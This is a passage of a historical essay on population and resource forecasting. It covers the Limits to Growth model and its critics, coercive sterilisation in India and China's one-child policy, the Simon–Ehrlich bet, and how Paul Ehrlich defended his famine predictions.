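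Steady improvement has a very different effect from a single jump. If resource use falls by a fraction d each year, total future use equals 1/d years of use at today's rate. A 250-year supply would never run out if use fell by 0.4% a year. But if the economy grows at 3% a year, resource use per unit of output would have to fall by about 3.4% a year, forever, unless people also kept finding new supplies.

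The Meadows group doubted that this was possible. Their book argued that such improvements get more expensive as they go on, giving the example of a sugar factory where removing all the organic waste from the water would cost a hundred times as much as removing 30% of it. Their reply to the Sussex group, printed in the same volume as the Sussex critique, added that the two sides held different views of humanity's place in nature and that no objective test could settle which was right. The sugar factory is the better argument, but it shows only that costs rise when cleaning up with a given technique, and the Sussex group were counting on new techniques.

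William Nordhaus, a Yale economist who later won the Nobel prize, criticized Forrester's earlier model in a 1973 paper subtitled "Measurement without Data". He made three main objections in an interview with Oltmans (1974), in *On Growth*. Forrester had assumed that population grows faster as people get richer, but the evidence showed the opposite. He had left out technical progress, although output per unit of input had been rising by 1.5 to 3% a year for a century. He had also left out prices, which rise as a material becomes scarce and lead people to use less of it or switch to something else.

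Forrester told Oltmans that the review rested on gross errors, such as mistaking a function for its derivative. He had a good case on population. The chemist Ugo Bardi, who defends the model in Resilience's *Why Economists Can’t Understand Complex Systems* (2018), explains that Nordhaus took one curve from the model, held the other influences constant, and compared it with real countries in which those influences had varied. When Forrester ran the whole model, birth rates fell with income, roughly as in the data. Nordhaus's objection applies even less to World3, because Meadows and colleagues explicitly assumed that industrialisation makes people want fewer children.

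Forrester's answers on the other two points were weaker. He argued that prices only ration a scarce resource and cannot put more of it in the ground. This is true of the total amount of copper in the earth's crust, but much less so of useful supply, since a higher price also pays for exploration and makes poorer ores and other materials worth using. He also said that his model allowed for the rising cost of extraction. On technology, he had counted scientific knowledge as part of capital, which wears out and has to be replaced. That represents the cost of education and research, but it leaves little room for the steady gains that Nordhaus had in mind.

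Two decades later Nordhaus (1992), in *Lethal Model 2*, reduced the dispute to a formula. Let n be population growth, μ the share of the remaining resources used each year, and h the rate of technical progress. The weights on them depend on how much land and resources contribute to output. With values he thought realistic, income per person keeps growing if

h > 0.2n + 0.1μ

If n is 1% and μ is 0.5%, progress has to exceed 0.25% a year to prevent decline, and in developed countries it had been between 1 and 2%. Leaving out progress, as he said the MIT team had done, therefore guarantees decline.

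But the formula also assumes that labour and capital can always substitute for resources. Nordhaus accepted that if some resource were essential and technical progress did not reduce the need for it, even perfect markets could not prevent decline. He concluded that the question was "ultimately an empirical matter", and that economists would have gone too far if they had called collapse impossible.

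### Checking the model against events

Hayes reports that Graham Turner, an Australian physicist, compared the 1972 runs with data for 1970 to 2000 and found a close match with the standard run. In 2021 the sustainability analyst Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four runs of a later version. The data best fitted two of them, one in which doubled resources lead to a pollution crisis and one in which rapid technical progress leads to a milder decline. Two years later Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's constants to fit data up to 2022. Their version still showed overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks were somewhat higher and came a few years later.

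These matches do not favour collapse over continued growth. In the standard run nearly everything grows until the early twenty-first century, as nearly everything did, so a model with no limits could have fitted the years from 1970 to 2000 equally well. Herrington noted that her four runs had not yet diverged much. The comparisons do rule out the runs in which the world stopped growing in the 1970s, but it was already clear that growth had continued. Refitting the constants has a similar weakness, because the data still come from the years of growth, while the collapse comes from the structure that the critics dispute.

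Checking the model's mechanism is more informative. In the standard run, industry fails because resources take more and more effort to extract, which people could observe before any peak. Nordhaus gave American figures for 1973 to 1989. Productivity rose by 6% a year in copper mining, 4.3% in iron mining and 3.4% in coal mining, compared with 0.7% in business outside farming. These gains are the opposite of what the model requires, but productivity in oil and gas fell by 3.5% a year, which fits the model. The figures cover only one country and stop in 1989, but they bear directly on the disputed claim that extraction becomes harder.

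The world has also passed some of the model's predicted peaks. World population reached 8 billion in 2022, a billion more than its peak in the standard run. Manufacturing output per person was higher in the early 2020s than in 2015, when it should have peaked. In the main run of the 1992 update, *Beyond the Limits*, food per person peaked in 1994 and then fell by 40% over three decades. Actual food per person has risen. *The Limits to Growth* had said that exact dates meant nothing, so none of this refutes its claim that growth will end by 2072. But each delay makes the early version of the forecast less credible, and later revisions have mostly changed the date and kept the mechanism.

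Hayes decided that World3 was "more a polemical tool than a scientific instrument", though he agreed that exponential growth cannot last. He contrasted it with climate models, which hundreds of researchers have built on well-understood physics and careful measurements. The computer scientist Ben Recht has since compared World3 with forecasts about AI.

### The Club today

The Club outlived both its founders. After Peccei died in 1984, King became president and gave it the secretariat and formal structure that Peccei had resisted. Its later leaders have included Anders Wijkman, a member of the European Parliament, and Mamphela Ramphele, whom the Club describes as its first African woman co-president. A small sponsored body could survive a fall in public interest far more easily than a group that depended on thousands of students.

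The Club's largest recent project is Earth4All, which Randers helped to lead and which uses a new computer model. The project's book, *Earth for All* (2022), compares two paths for the rest of the century. On the worse path, it forecasts warming of about 2.5°C, growing inequality and a rising risk that some societies will break down, but no sudden worldwide collapse like the one in the standard run. This revises the earlier forecast in both severity and mechanism. Some of the older language remains. *The Limits to Growth and the Return of Models of Doom*, a critical blog post by eoinaldo, quotes the climate scientist Johan Rockström praising Dennis Meadows for always stressing that he was not making predictions, and then adding that the world still follows "a pathway to disaster". In August 2026 the Club was publishing essays on biodiversity agreements and on how to reinvent democracy.

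## Forced birth control in India and China, and the part the forecasts played

ZPG asked Americans to have smaller families voluntarily, but officials in India and China forced millions of people to have fewer children. Historians disagree about how far Western forecasts of famine and collapse were responsible. Both governments had their own reasons for wanting slower population growth, so the answer depends on who read which forecast, who paid, and who made the decisions.

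### Proposals for sterilisation and triage

In July 1967, ten months before Ehrlich's book came out, the Indian health minister Sripati Chandrasekhar announced plans for a law limiting families to three children. It would have meant sterilising 46 million husbands, according to a news report of the time reprinted by Dawn (2017). Chandrasekhar said that India had 515 million people, was adding 13 million a year, and could not feed, house or school them adequately. The cabinet rejected the idea.

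The best-known Western call for compulsory sterilisation in India was a response to an Indian proposal. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), Ehrlich wrote that the United States should have pressed India to go ahead with the plan, and should have sent helicopters, surgical instruments and doctors to train the staff. He called this "coercion in a good cause". He also cited an estimate that 1,000 surgeons or assistants working full-time would need eight years to operate on the men who already qualified for sterilisation.

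Ehrlich took his policy on food aid from *Famine 1975!* (1967), by the agronomist William Paddock and his brother Paul, a former diplomat. The Paddocks proposed applying triage to hungry countries, as military doctors do when they have too many casualties and treat only those whom treatment can save. They thought Libya could manage without American food because it had oil money, Pakistan might become self-sufficient with help, and India was probably beyond saving and should get nothing. Ehrlich saw "no rational choice" except some form of this plan. He also suggested treating parts of a country separately, so that West Pakistan might receive aid and East Pakistan might not.

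The ecologist Garrett Hardin made a similar case in 1974 with his "lifeboat ethics". He imagined a boat with 50 people aboard, room for ten more, and a hundred swimmers in the water. Taking everyone would sink the boat, and Hardin argued for taking no one, because the empty places were a safety margin. He concluded that rich countries should neither send food aid nor admit immigrants. He thought food aid would let poor populations grow until more people starved.

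Triage depends on an accurate forecast, but it can also hide a forecast's errors. If a doctor wrongly classes a patient as hopeless and withholds treatment, the patient dies and the doctor seems to have been right. *Regulating Reproduction in the Era of the Planetary “Population Bomb”*, by the historian Mytheli Sreenivas, reports that India's wheat harvest grew by 150% within five years of the introduction of new seeds. If the United States had stopped its food shipments in 1967, many Indians might have starved before that harvest, and the Paddocks' forecast would have looked correct.

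### Food aid under Lyndon Johnson

President Lyndon Johnson continued to help India but used food as leverage. The secret *Memorandum From Robert Komer of the National Security Council Staff*, written in the mid-1960s, suggested that Johnson might gradually use foreign aid as an incentive for birth control. Johnson received a forecast from Lester Brown, a young economist at the Department of Agriculture who had just visited India. The agriculture secretary, Orville Freeman, sent Johnson part of Brown's report in December 1965. Komer remarked that India's prime minister would keep coming back to Johnson because only the United States could solve India's food crisis.

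Johnson then released grain in small instalments, which officials called the "short tether". Population was only one of his concerns. He also wanted India to commit to improving its agriculture, according to a participant's account in The Globalist, and he was angry about Indian criticism of the Vietnam War. He told Freeman that India would have to give something in return, in a telephone call transcribed in the Miller Center's *No “One-Way Deal”* (1966). Nobody kept a record of what he and Prime Minister Indira Gandhi said about population when she visited Washington in 1966, but Johnson reported afterwards that her government agreed food and population were linked. Soon after her return, Gandhi accepted a committee's recommendations for reversing a decline in the use of intrauterine devices (IUDs), as the historian Gyan Prakash recounts in *The Prehistory of Turkman Gate*.

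American officials did not openly ask for compulsion. Johnson called for "voluntary family planning programs" in countries short of food. According to the Office of the Historian's *Editorial Note*, members of Congress feared serious food shortages within a few years when they set aside money for birth control abroad, but they wanted it to go only to voluntary programmes. But a programme is hard to call voluntary if a government adopts it to keep grain arriving during a drought.

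### Money, targets and payments

India adopted family planning as national policy in 1952. The Ford Foundation, an American charity, made its first large grant to the Indian health ministry in 1959, placed consultants in the ministry and paid for pilot projects. In 1966 the US government replaced Ford as the largest foreign donor. The World Bank lent $66 million for sterilisation, according to Al Jazeera's *India forcibly sterilised 8m men*. Sreenivas notes that foreign money never exceeded 10% of India's total health budget. The foreign share of spending on birth control alone must have been higher, and the donors' advice also mattered.

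Advisers favoured methods that left little up to the patient. At a 1962 conference in New York on the IUD, Dr Robert Wilson suggested that "perhaps the individual patient is expendable in the general scheme of things". The Population Council, which John D. Rockefeller 3rd had founded, supplied India with a million IUDs. They arrived unsterilised, with one inserter for every twenty devices, and poorly trained staff fitted them in haste. Many women had pain or heavy bleeding that the staff ignored, and from 1967 large numbers of women refused the device.

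In 1966 the Indian government also began paying for results, as Ford, the World Bank and other foreign advisers had recommended. It gave the states 11 rupees for each IUD, 30 for each vasectomy and 40 for each woman sterilised, to divide among patients, staff and the "motivators" who brought patients in. Drought made the payments hard to refuse. In Bihar, which had been far behind its targets, 100,000 people accepted an operation or an IUD in the famine year of 1966–67, and 200,000 the next year. Prakash concludes that force was already part of the programme, because hungry people were agreeing to surgery for money.

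### India's Emergency, 1975 to 1977

In June 1975 a court found Indira Gandhi guilty of malpractice in the 1971 election. She declared a state of emergency, censored the press and jailed thousands of opponents. Her son Sanjay, who held no government office, took charge of the drive to reduce births. In April 1976 the government announced a new policy with higher payments and new targets. According to the text in NPTEL's *National Population Policy*, the government did not pass a national law on compulsory sterilisation because clinics in many areas could not have coped, but it invited states to pass their own. Maharashtra passed one, but the Emergency ended before the central government approved it.

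Officials could pressure people into sterilisation without such a law. *Fatal Misconception*, by the historian Matthew Connelly, lists things that people could get only after sterilisation, including irrigation water, electricity, ration cards, rickshaw licences and medical care (quoted in Econlib, 2008). Public employees had quotas, which they could meet with certificates showing that they had persuaded someone else to have the operation. One Delhi schoolteacher threatened to fail pupils whose parents did not hand over certificates. Middlemen bought and sold the certificates. The anthropologist Emma Tarlo, whose research Sreenivas describes, found that anyone with money or influence could pass the demand on to someone weaker, until it reached people who could meet it only by being sterilised themselves.

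The Ministry of Home Affairs' *Data on Sterilization* (2025) reproduces the official counts from the Shah Commission, which investigated the Emergency after it ended.

| Year | Target | Sterilisations |
|---|---|---|
| 1975–76 | 2,485,000 | 2,624,755 |
| 1976–77 | 4,255,500 | 8,132,209 |

In the second year, India carried out nearly twice its target number of sterilisations. Delhi, with a target of 29,000, recorded 138,517. The commission heard of 1,774 deaths linked to sterilisation, about one for every 6,000 operations. The true number was probably higher, since families had to report the deaths. The commission also received 548 complaints about the sterilisation of unmarried people. The total of 10.8 million operations includes people who wanted to be sterilised as well as those who were forced. About three-quarters of the patients in 1976–77 were men.

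Gandhi called an election for March 1977 and lost both her majority and her own seat. Her Congress party did worst in the northern states, where the campaign had been harshest. Connelly reads the result as individual voters rejecting population control. Sreenivas thinks this overstates the case, because Gandhi was back in power by 1980.

The state figures also complicate Connelly's reading. Andhra Pradesh, in the south, had about half the population of Uttar Pradesh but recorded nearly as many sterilisations in 1976–77. Congress won 41 of the 42 seats in Andhra Pradesh and none of the 85 in Uttar Pradesh. Voters probably cared less about the number of operations than about how officials obtained them and what else officials did during the Emergency.

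Sterilisations fell below a million in 1977–78. The programme continued, but the new government treated vasectomy as the abuse, and women made up more than 80% of the patients that year.

### Foreign alarm or Indian politics

Connelly traces India's programme to an international movement that had feared the growth of Asian and African populations for decades. The record of foreign advice supports him. In 1970 a Ford Foundation report to the Indian government suggested that the problem was urgent enough that compulsory sterilisation might be warranted. When sterilisations dropped in the mid-1970s, the World Bank complained that the programme had lost momentum, according to a member of the Rajya Sabha, India's upper house, who spoke there (1974). During the Emergency the Bank's president, Robert McNamara, praised India for at last moving to deal with its "population problem", according to Smithsonian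 magazine.

But Indian leaders had also long wanted such measures. In 1940 a planning committee of the Congress party warned that the "inferior social strata" were outbreeding the upper castes. Madras paid people to be sterilised before the national government did. One member of parliament proposed sterilising the "unfit" in 1953, and another introduced a bill to do so in 1964, as she recalled in the debate on *The Sterilisation of the Unfit Bill, 1964* (1969). Even these proposals had foreign models, since a supporter of the bill defended it by citing American sterilisation laws.

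The harshest measures of the Emergency came after Indian harvests had improved greatly, which also weakens the link between those measures and the famine forecast. By then officials mostly defended population control as a remedy for poverty, so better harvests did not lead them to reconsider it.

Foreign donors deserve much of the blame for the targets, payments and haste of the 1960s, but Gandhi and her circle decided to suspend civil liberties and drive up the number of sterilisations in 1976. *The Population Bomb* played a smaller part than critics often claim, because the conditions on food aid, the payments and the plan for compulsory sterilisation all came before it. Smithsonian magazine reports that Ehrlich did not feel responsible for the abuses and never advocated the brutality of the programmes. This is a fair point about causes but a weak defence of his judgement, since he had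 endorsed coercion in India specifically.

### Song Jian and the one-child policy

The connection with a Western forecast is much more direct in China. Song Jian was a missile scientist who had trained in the Soviet Union and specialised in control theory, the mathematics of steering a system towards a target. His patron was Qian Xuesen, Mao Zedong's trusted science adviser, according to the UCI School of Social Sciences' *Of Population Projections and Projectiles* (2010). On trips to Europe in the 1970s, Song found mathematical work on population inspired by the Club of Rome. After Mao's death in 1976, Chinese leaders wanted advice that looked scientific, and few social scientists had computers or access to powerful officials.

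Song treated births as the control, like the steering of a missile, and the size of the population a century later as the target. A rough calculation shows why his results were so alarming. If women have f children each and replacement takes about 2.1, each generation is about f/2.1 times as large as the one before. A century contains about 3.7 generations, so at three children per woman the population grows by a factor of (3/2.1)^3.7, which is also about 3.7. A population of nearly a billion would then grow to well over three billion. China's population was also young, which raises the total further. Song's team used a more detailed model and projected more than four billion people by 2080. They put the ideal at 650 to 700 million, which China could reach in a hundred years only if fertility fell far below two children per woman.

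The projection depended heavily on the starting fertility rate. Three children per woman was the rate in about 1975. When the team used 2.3, their estimate for 1978, the projected population in 2080 was about 2.1 billion, half as large as with three. Either projection would be a good forecast only if fertility stayed constant for a hundred years, and Chinese fertility had halved in the previous ten years.

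The anthropologist Susan Greenhalgh argues in *Science, Modernity, and the Making of China's One‐Child Policy* (2003) that the policy's core ideas came from Western science. In *Missile Science, Population Science* (2005), she adds that Song modified the Club of Rome's work "boldly and arbitrarily" and used it to persuade the leadership that every couple should have only one child. Her book *Just one child* contrasts the analyses of Song's group with those of two other Chinese schools, one of Marxist statisticians and one of Marxist humanists. Liang Zhongtang, a critic of the one-child plan, proposed letting couples have two children if they married late and spaced the births.

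On 25 September 1980 the Communist Party announced that, with very few exceptions, couples could have only one child, as Salvo's *China Bound* recounts. But senior officials had been promoting one-child families since 1979, before Song's projections appeared in the newspapers. They had promised to raise income per person sharply by 2000, and a smaller population would make that easier. Song therefore probably did more to make the policy strict and universal than to start it.

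The state also already had the means to enforce it. In the 1970s, the "later, longer, fewer" campaign had urged couples to marry later, wait longer between births and have fewer children. Fertility fell from nearly six children per woman in 1970 to fewer than three in 1979. This strongly suggests that China did not need a one-child rule to avoid Song's worst curve. It is less clear that persuasion would have been enough, because local officials in the 1970s had also pressed women into abortions and sterilisations.

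China's worst year was 1983, when Qian Xinzhong, the minister in charge of family planning, required IUDs for women with one child, sterilisation of one partner in couples with two or more, and abortion of unauthorised pregnancies. The health ministry recorded about 21 million sterilisations that year, roughly four-fifths of them on women, and 14 million abortions. That was nearly twice as many sterilisations as India had recorded in two years. After widespread anger in the countryside, the party relaxed the rule in 1984, and many provinces went on to allow rural couples a second child if the first was a girl. The government let all couples have two children from January 2016 and three from 2021.

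### Opposition inside the population movement

Some people who wanted slower population growth objected early. In 1953 India's health minister, Rajkumari Amrit Kaur, opposed the proposal to sterilise the unfit, though she later accepted a national family planning programme. At the 1962 conference Don Jessen, a Chicago doctor who had tested the IUD on poor patients, advised against using it on them without close medical supervision. At Bucharest in 1974 Rockefeller called for a reappraisal and said population programmes should be part of wider development and improve the position of women.

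Their objections had little effect on the organisations that funded the programmes. In 1983 the United Nations gave its first Population Award to Indira Gandhi and Qian Xinzhong. The History News Network review *Matthew Connelly*, which defends modern family planning, concludes that population planners were "inexcusably quiet for too long" about forced sterilisation but have since learned from it.

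### The argument from extreme stakes

Ehrlich, the Paddocks and Wilson all relied on a version of the same argument. Suppose a disaster has probability p and would cost L lives, and a harsh measure would cut that probability by a fraction r at a cost of C lives. The measure seems justified if

p × r × L > C

If L is 300 million, the measure passes easily even when p and r are both 1%, because the expected saving is 30,000 lives, many times the 1,774 deaths reported to the Shah Commission. With a large enough L, this reasoning seems to justify almost anything, and critics find the same reasoning in some drastic proposals about AI.

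But a large L does not help if the measure barely affects the disaster. Ehrlich wrote that even drastic population control takes decades to work, so sterilising fathers in 1968 could have done almost nothing about a famine in the 1970s. These men already had three children, and some would have had no more anyway. The fraction r can also be negative. After the Emergency, sterilisations in India fell by almost nine-tenths, and some of the people who then avoided the clinics would presumably have chosen the operation freely.

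Another problem with the inequality is that it compares coercion with doing nothing instead of with the best milder policy. If a voluntary programme would cut the risk by 30% and a forced one by 32%, only the extra 2 percentage points count in favour of force. *Compulsory Sterilization in India*, an article in the Catholic magazine Commonweal, proposed that a government should resort to compulsion only after other methods had failed, and doubted that India had given them a fair chance.

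Sreenivas gives evidence for that doubt. Village women asked family planning workers for milk, infertility treatment, and a school for their daughters, but the workers treated such services mainly as inducements to accept birth control. In 1966 the government took maternal and child health away from its family planning department so that field staff could concentrate on birth control. In China, Liang later got permission to test his two-child plan in Yicheng, a rural county, where the population then grew more slowly than the national average. We can't tell from one county what would have happened everywhere, but the government could have run such a test before 1980.

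Adding up lives also hides who suffered the harm, which rarely fell on the officials who set the targets. Hardin had defended only "mutual coercion, mutually agreed upon" by most of the people affected. India's poor could not give such agreement while the government had suspended elections and censored the press, and Chinese villagers had no vote on the rule.

Ehrlich also assumed that if the world ended up with too few people, the mistake would be easy to correct. He joked that unskilled labour could produce more people and would enjoy the work. But sterilised couples could not easily have more children. China has also struggled to raise its birth rate, though housing costs and other changes have also contributed. Births there fell from about 18 million in 2016, the first year of the two-child rule, to about 9.5 million in 2024.

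## How population forecasters defended themselves when the famines did not come, 1974 to 2026

While officials in India and China were forcing birth rates down, the forecast that had alarmed Western activists was failing. Grain prices soared in 1973 and 1974, then fell. Ehrlich had written in 1968 that hundreds of millions of people would starve in the 1970s, and in a later edition he extended this to the 1980s. Neither decade brought deaths on that scale. He spent much of the next half-century explaining why and insisting he had been right about the danger.

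### What the forecast left out

Fertiliser raises wheat yields, but traditional varieties grew tall and top-heavy when heavily fertilised and fell over before harvest. In Mexico, the American plant breeder Norman Borlaug crossed local wheats with descendants of a short-stalked Japanese variety. The new plants could hold up a heavier head of grain, and they put more of their growth into grain instead of straw. Breeders in the Philippines did much the same for rice. In 1966 they released IR8, which also ripened weeks sooner, so many farmers could grow two crops a year. The new varieties needed fertiliser and reliable water to do well. Farmers in northern India sank wells, and India's fertiliser use rose from under a million tonnes a year in the mid-1960s to over 12 million in 1990. People came to call these changes the Green Revolution.

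India is the clearest test of the forecast, because Ehrlich had singled it out. Its farmers harvested about 12 million tonnes of wheat in 1965, 20 million in 1970 and 55 million in 1991. Raymond Ewell, the specialist Ehrlich quoted, could not see how India could feed another 200 million people by 1980. In 1980 India had about 180 million more people than in 1967. It had avoided mass famine, though many of its children were still undernourished.

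The rest of the world moved in the same direction. The yields, growth rates and birth rates below are United Nations figures for the first year of each decade, and the famine deaths are rough totals for the whole decade.

| Decade | Cereal yield (tonnes per hectare) | Population growth per year | Children per woman | Famine deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 1.8 | 2.1% | 4.8 | about 3 million |
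| 1980s | 2.2 | 1.8% | 3.7 | 1 to 2 million |
| 1990s | 2.8 | 1.7% | 3.3 | 1 to 3 million |
| 2000s | 3.1 | 1.4% | 2.7 | under 1 million |
| 2010s | 3.6 | 1.3% | 2.6 | under 1 million |

Estimates of famine deaths in North Korea in the 1990s differ especially widely. But all these totals are far below the toll of China's famine of 1959 to 1961, which killed at least 15 million people and was largely caused by government policy.

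Smaller families began to matter later than higher yields did. If world population had kept growing at 2.1% a year after 1970, it would have been only about 3% larger in 1980 than it was. Slower population growth therefore can't explain why the 1970s passed without mass famine, which must be due mostly to food production. By 2020 the same growth rate would have produced about 10.6 billion people instead of 7.9 billion, so falling fertility made it much easier to feed the world in the later decades.

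Ehrlich also treated famine mainly as a shortage of food per person. The economist Amartya Sen later found that Bangladesh had more food per person in 1974, the year of its famine, than in any other year from 1971 to 1975. Floods had cost farm labourers their wages while the price of rice rose sharply, so they could not afford the available food.

Some of this was visible when Ehrlich wrote. Mexico no longer needed to import wheat by 1956, and India had bought 18,000 tonnes of Mexican seed in 1966. In the spring of 1968, as the book was going on sale, Indian farmers beat their previous record wheat harvest by about a third. Birth rates were already falling in Taiwan, South Korea and Singapore. In 1967 the demographer Donald Bogue had predicted that world population growth would slow from then on and approach zero by 2000. Growth did slow, but far less quickly than he expected. Nobody could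 have known in 1968 how quickly farmers elsewhere would take up the new seeds, or that women in a country as poor as Bangladesh would soon have far fewer children. Still, the evidence at the time supported mass famine only as one possibility among several.

### The Simon–Ehrlich bet

In 1980 the economist Julian Simon offered to bet on a related question, whether population growth makes raw materials scarcer. Simon thought any scarcity would be temporary, because high prices lead people to use less, look for new supplies, recycle and invent substitutes. He let his opponent choose the materials and any period longer than a year, and bet that their prices would fall after adjusting for inflation. Ehrlich accepted, together with the scientists John Harte and John Holdren. They chose chromium, copper, nickel, tin and tungsten, and worked out how much of each metal $200 would buy. According to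 *Luck or Insight* (Pooley and Tupy, 2020), the two sides signed a contract on 6 October 1980, with a clause that cancelled the bet if the United States was at war when the bet ended in September 1990.

The loser would pay the change in the real price. If the same quantities of metal cost V dollars in 1990, and consumer prices had risen by a factor I, Ehrlich's side owed

1000 × I − V

dollars, or collected money if the result was negative. American consumer prices rose by about 58%, so the metals had to be worth about $1,580 for Ehrlich to break even. They were worth about $1,000. Simon received a cheque for $576.07 in the post, along with a sheet of metal prices and no note, as Weeks (2014), in *The Bet*, relates.

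Adjusted for inflation, this was a fall of about 36%, the same figure Pooley and Tupy give. Some accounts give a larger fall, such as NPR's (2014) average of 50%, but the prices of the individual metals support the lower number. Tin and tungsten became more than 60% cheaper, copper about 20%, and nickel and chromium only slightly, according to Our World in Data's *Who would have won the Simon-Ehrlich bet over different decades* (2025). Without the adjustment, the five metals together cost about the same as ten years earlier, so Ehrlich lost because most other prices had risen.

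Simon was lucky with the decade. In *Luck or Skill?*, Kiel, Matheson and Golembiewski (2009) replayed the bet over all 98 ten-year periods from 1900 to 2007. Ehrlich would have won 61.2% of them, with an average gain of 10.5% across all the periods. Pooley and Tupy replied with prices measured in hours of work instead of dollars, which has Simon winning 54.2% of the time, or 69.9% if war years are left out. But a price in hours of work falls whenever wages rise, even if the metal is no easier to find, so it measures how affordable metals are rather than how scarce. The 61.2% figure is also weaker evidence than it looks, because the periods overlap and the data cover fewer than eleven separate decades. It is like getting six or seven heads in eleven coin tosses.

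Prices over a longer period favour Simon. Our World in Data found that the five metals cost roughly what they did in 1900, although the world now produces 40 times as much copper each year and 250 times as much nickel. But the conclusion depends on the choice of materials and dates. Kirchner, in *The Simon-Ehrlich wager over 124 years*, cites research that finds a modest upward trend since 1950 in the real prices of 42 commodities.

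The bet tested whether population growth makes metals more expensive within ten years. It did not test the famine forecast, because the basket contained no food, though Simon's original offer had included grain. The world's population grew by nearly 900 million in the 1980s, and Ehrlich's side had picked both the metals and the period. They may have picked badly, since Emmett and Grabowski (2022) calculate in *Better lucky than good* that with a carefully chosen basket Ehrlich should have won more often than not.

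Ehrlich dismissed the result. In a column by Donella Meadows, who co-wrote *The Limits to Growth*, he compared Simon to a man who jumps off the Empire State Building and says how well things are going as he passes the tenth floor. In 1995 he and the climate scientist Stephen Schneider proposed new bets at $1,000 each. *The Simon-Ehrlich Rematch*, a post on the economist Bryan Caplan's blog, lists some of them: that 2002 to 2004 would be warmer than 1992 to 1994, and that the air would hold more carbon dioxide and nitrous oxide in 2004 than in 1994. Ehrlich would have won all three, though the temperature bet was easier than it looked because the 1991 eruption of Mount Pinatubo had made 1992 to 1994 cooler.

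Simon refused the whole list because it was not about human well-being. *Truth Serum*, another post on the blog, quotes his reply that he was predicting better performances at the next Olympics, while his opponents wanted to bet on things like the condition of the track. The distinction is reasonable, but the price of tungsten does not measure well-being directly either. The Ehrlichs wrote that they had hoped to make Simon retract his claims, give money to environmental charities or show that he would not back up his rhetoric. According to *Is Ehrlich the Least Hansonian Thinker Ever?*, they added that bets were a poor way to settle disputes.

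### Too early, or prevented

Paul and Anne Ehrlich gave their fullest defence in "The Population Bomb Revisited" (2009). Anne had helped write the original book, though only Paul was named on the cover. They admitted that the famines had been smaller than they expected and gave the Green Revolution as the main reason. They also wrote that the book's most serious flaw was being much too optimistic about the future.

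One of Ehrlich's defenses, which he gave to the New York Times in 2015, was that ecologists think about time very differently from ordinary people. But he had given dates, which weakens this defense. If his forecast had merely been early, it should also have looked more plausible as time passed, but crop yields kept rising and population growth kept slowing.

Borlaug provides the best support for the claim that the danger was only postponed. When he accepted the Nobel Peace Prize in 1970, he said that the Green Revolution had won the world a breathing space of about three decades, and that its success would not last unless people also curbed population growth. He had done as much as anyone to prevent famine, yet he agreed with Ehrlich about the underlying problem. But his warning was conditional, and people partly met the condition. By 2000 population growth had slowed by a third and cereal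 yields had risen by about 70%. Borlaug then said that the world had, or would soon have, the technology to feed 10 billion people, though he never thought this would happen by itself. The gains also had drawbacks. In the Indian Punjab, for example, farmers have pumped groundwater faster than rain replaces it. But if empty wells caused a food shortage in the 2040s, that would not show that the forecast for the 1970s was merely early.

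Other defenders say that the warning helped prevent the disaster. Forty years after the book, the introduction to Publishers Weekly's *PW Talks with Paul and Anne Ehrlich* credited "some progress" with heading off some of the direst predictions. Fear of famine did help produce the Green Revolution. The Rockefeller and Ford foundations paid for much of the breeding, and Johnson used food aid to push India into investing in its farms. But all of this began before Ehrlich's book came out, and India's harvests improved because people did something quite different from what he recommended. He had written that no crash programme could prevent the famine, and he had wanted to cut off food aid to India.

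Ehrlich has a better claim to some credit for birth control. Dorling (2026), in the otherwise very critical *Paul R. Ehrlich obituary*, thinks the book helped make contraception available around the world. Access to contraception can lower birth rates without compulsion. In 1977, health workers in Matlab, in rural Bangladesh, began bringing contraceptives to women's homes in about half the villages. The economists Shareen Joshi and Paul Schultz later found that women in those villages had about 15% fewer children than women in the others. The effect was worthwhile, but it took years to build up, so it could not have averted a famine in the 1970s.

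### Scenarios, hunger and the move to climate

The Ehrlichs thought including scenarios was their biggest tactical error, because critics quoted them as failed predictions. They were right to object, but the sentence about hundreds of millions starving is in the book's prologue, not in a scenario. Critics have also overstated some of Paul Ehrlich's other remarks. The Washington Examiner's *The dark legacy of Paul Ehrlich's Population Bomb* says he called it "likely" that England would not exist in 2000. According to Our World in Data, he said he would "take even money" on it. Even money means a 50% chance, which was a wild estimate, but England's survival is only weak evidence against him, like the earthquake that did not happen at New Madrid.

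The Ehrlichs also pointed out that hunger and related diseases had killed many people since 1968, at least 200 million by their 1990 estimate and perhaps 300 million by their 2009 one. Most were children weakened by malnutrition, and critics who say only that no famine came tend to overlook these deaths. But Paul Ehrlich had forecast a huge increase in such deaths. Two hundred million deaths in the 1970s would have meant 20 million a year, at a time when roughly 47 million people a year died of all causes. Even by the Ehrlichs' own totals, the toll fell from about 9 million a year before 1990 to about 5 million a year afterwards.

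In later life Ehrlich put more weight on climate change and the loss of species. *The Population Bomb* had mentioned the warming effect of carbon dioxide, so the subject was not entirely new. Ceballos and Ehrlich (2023) called the extinction of whole groups of animals "a serious threat to the stability of civilization". The Washington Examiner's *Paul Ehrlich is dead. Regrettably, his legacy isn’t* criticizes Scott Pelley of the CBS programme *60 Minutes* for telling viewers in 2023 that Ehrlich might have lived to see some of his "dire prophecies" come true.

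The evidence for global warming is strong, but it does not vindicate a forecast about food, and population growth explains less of the warming than Ehrlich's argument needs. The historian of science Naomi Oreskes writes in *Why is it so Hard to Talk About Population?* (Prickly Paradigm Press) that population is not even a major driver of climate change. Between 1990 and 2023, most of the new people were born in countries that emit very little. China alone accounted for about three-fifths of the increase in fossil-fuel emissions, and its emissions nearly quintupled while its population grew by only a quarter. World totals seem to contradict Oreskes because they combine countries with such different emissions. Over the same period, world population grew by about half and emissions by about two-thirds, so emissions per person hardly rose.

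Dorling uses algebra to argue that environmental damage has nothing to do with population numbers. He starts from Ehrlich and Holdren's 1971 equation I = P × A × T, where I is environmental damage, P is population, A is consumption per person and T is the damage done per unit of consumption. Since A is total consumption C divided by P, Dorling cancels P and gets I = C × T. His conclusion doesn't follow, because C depends partly on how many people there are. The equation is true by definition, so it cannot show that population is the main cause of damage or that it is irrelevant.

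### Zero Population Growth becomes Population Connection

With American birth rates already low, immigration was the obvious next subject for ZPG. John Tanton, a Michigan eye doctor who was ZPG's president from 1975 to 1977, wanted the group to campaign for lower immigration. Many of his colleagues were reluctant to make this a priority, and in 1979 he founded the Federation for American Immigration Reform, which became one of the country's main lobbies for restricting immigration.

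The quarrel spread to other environmental groups. In 1998 members of the Sierra Club, one of the largest such groups, voted by about 60% to 40% to stay neutral on immigration. A decade later Scientific American's *Population and Sustainability* reported that the bitter immigration debate had helped keep American population growth out of national discussion.

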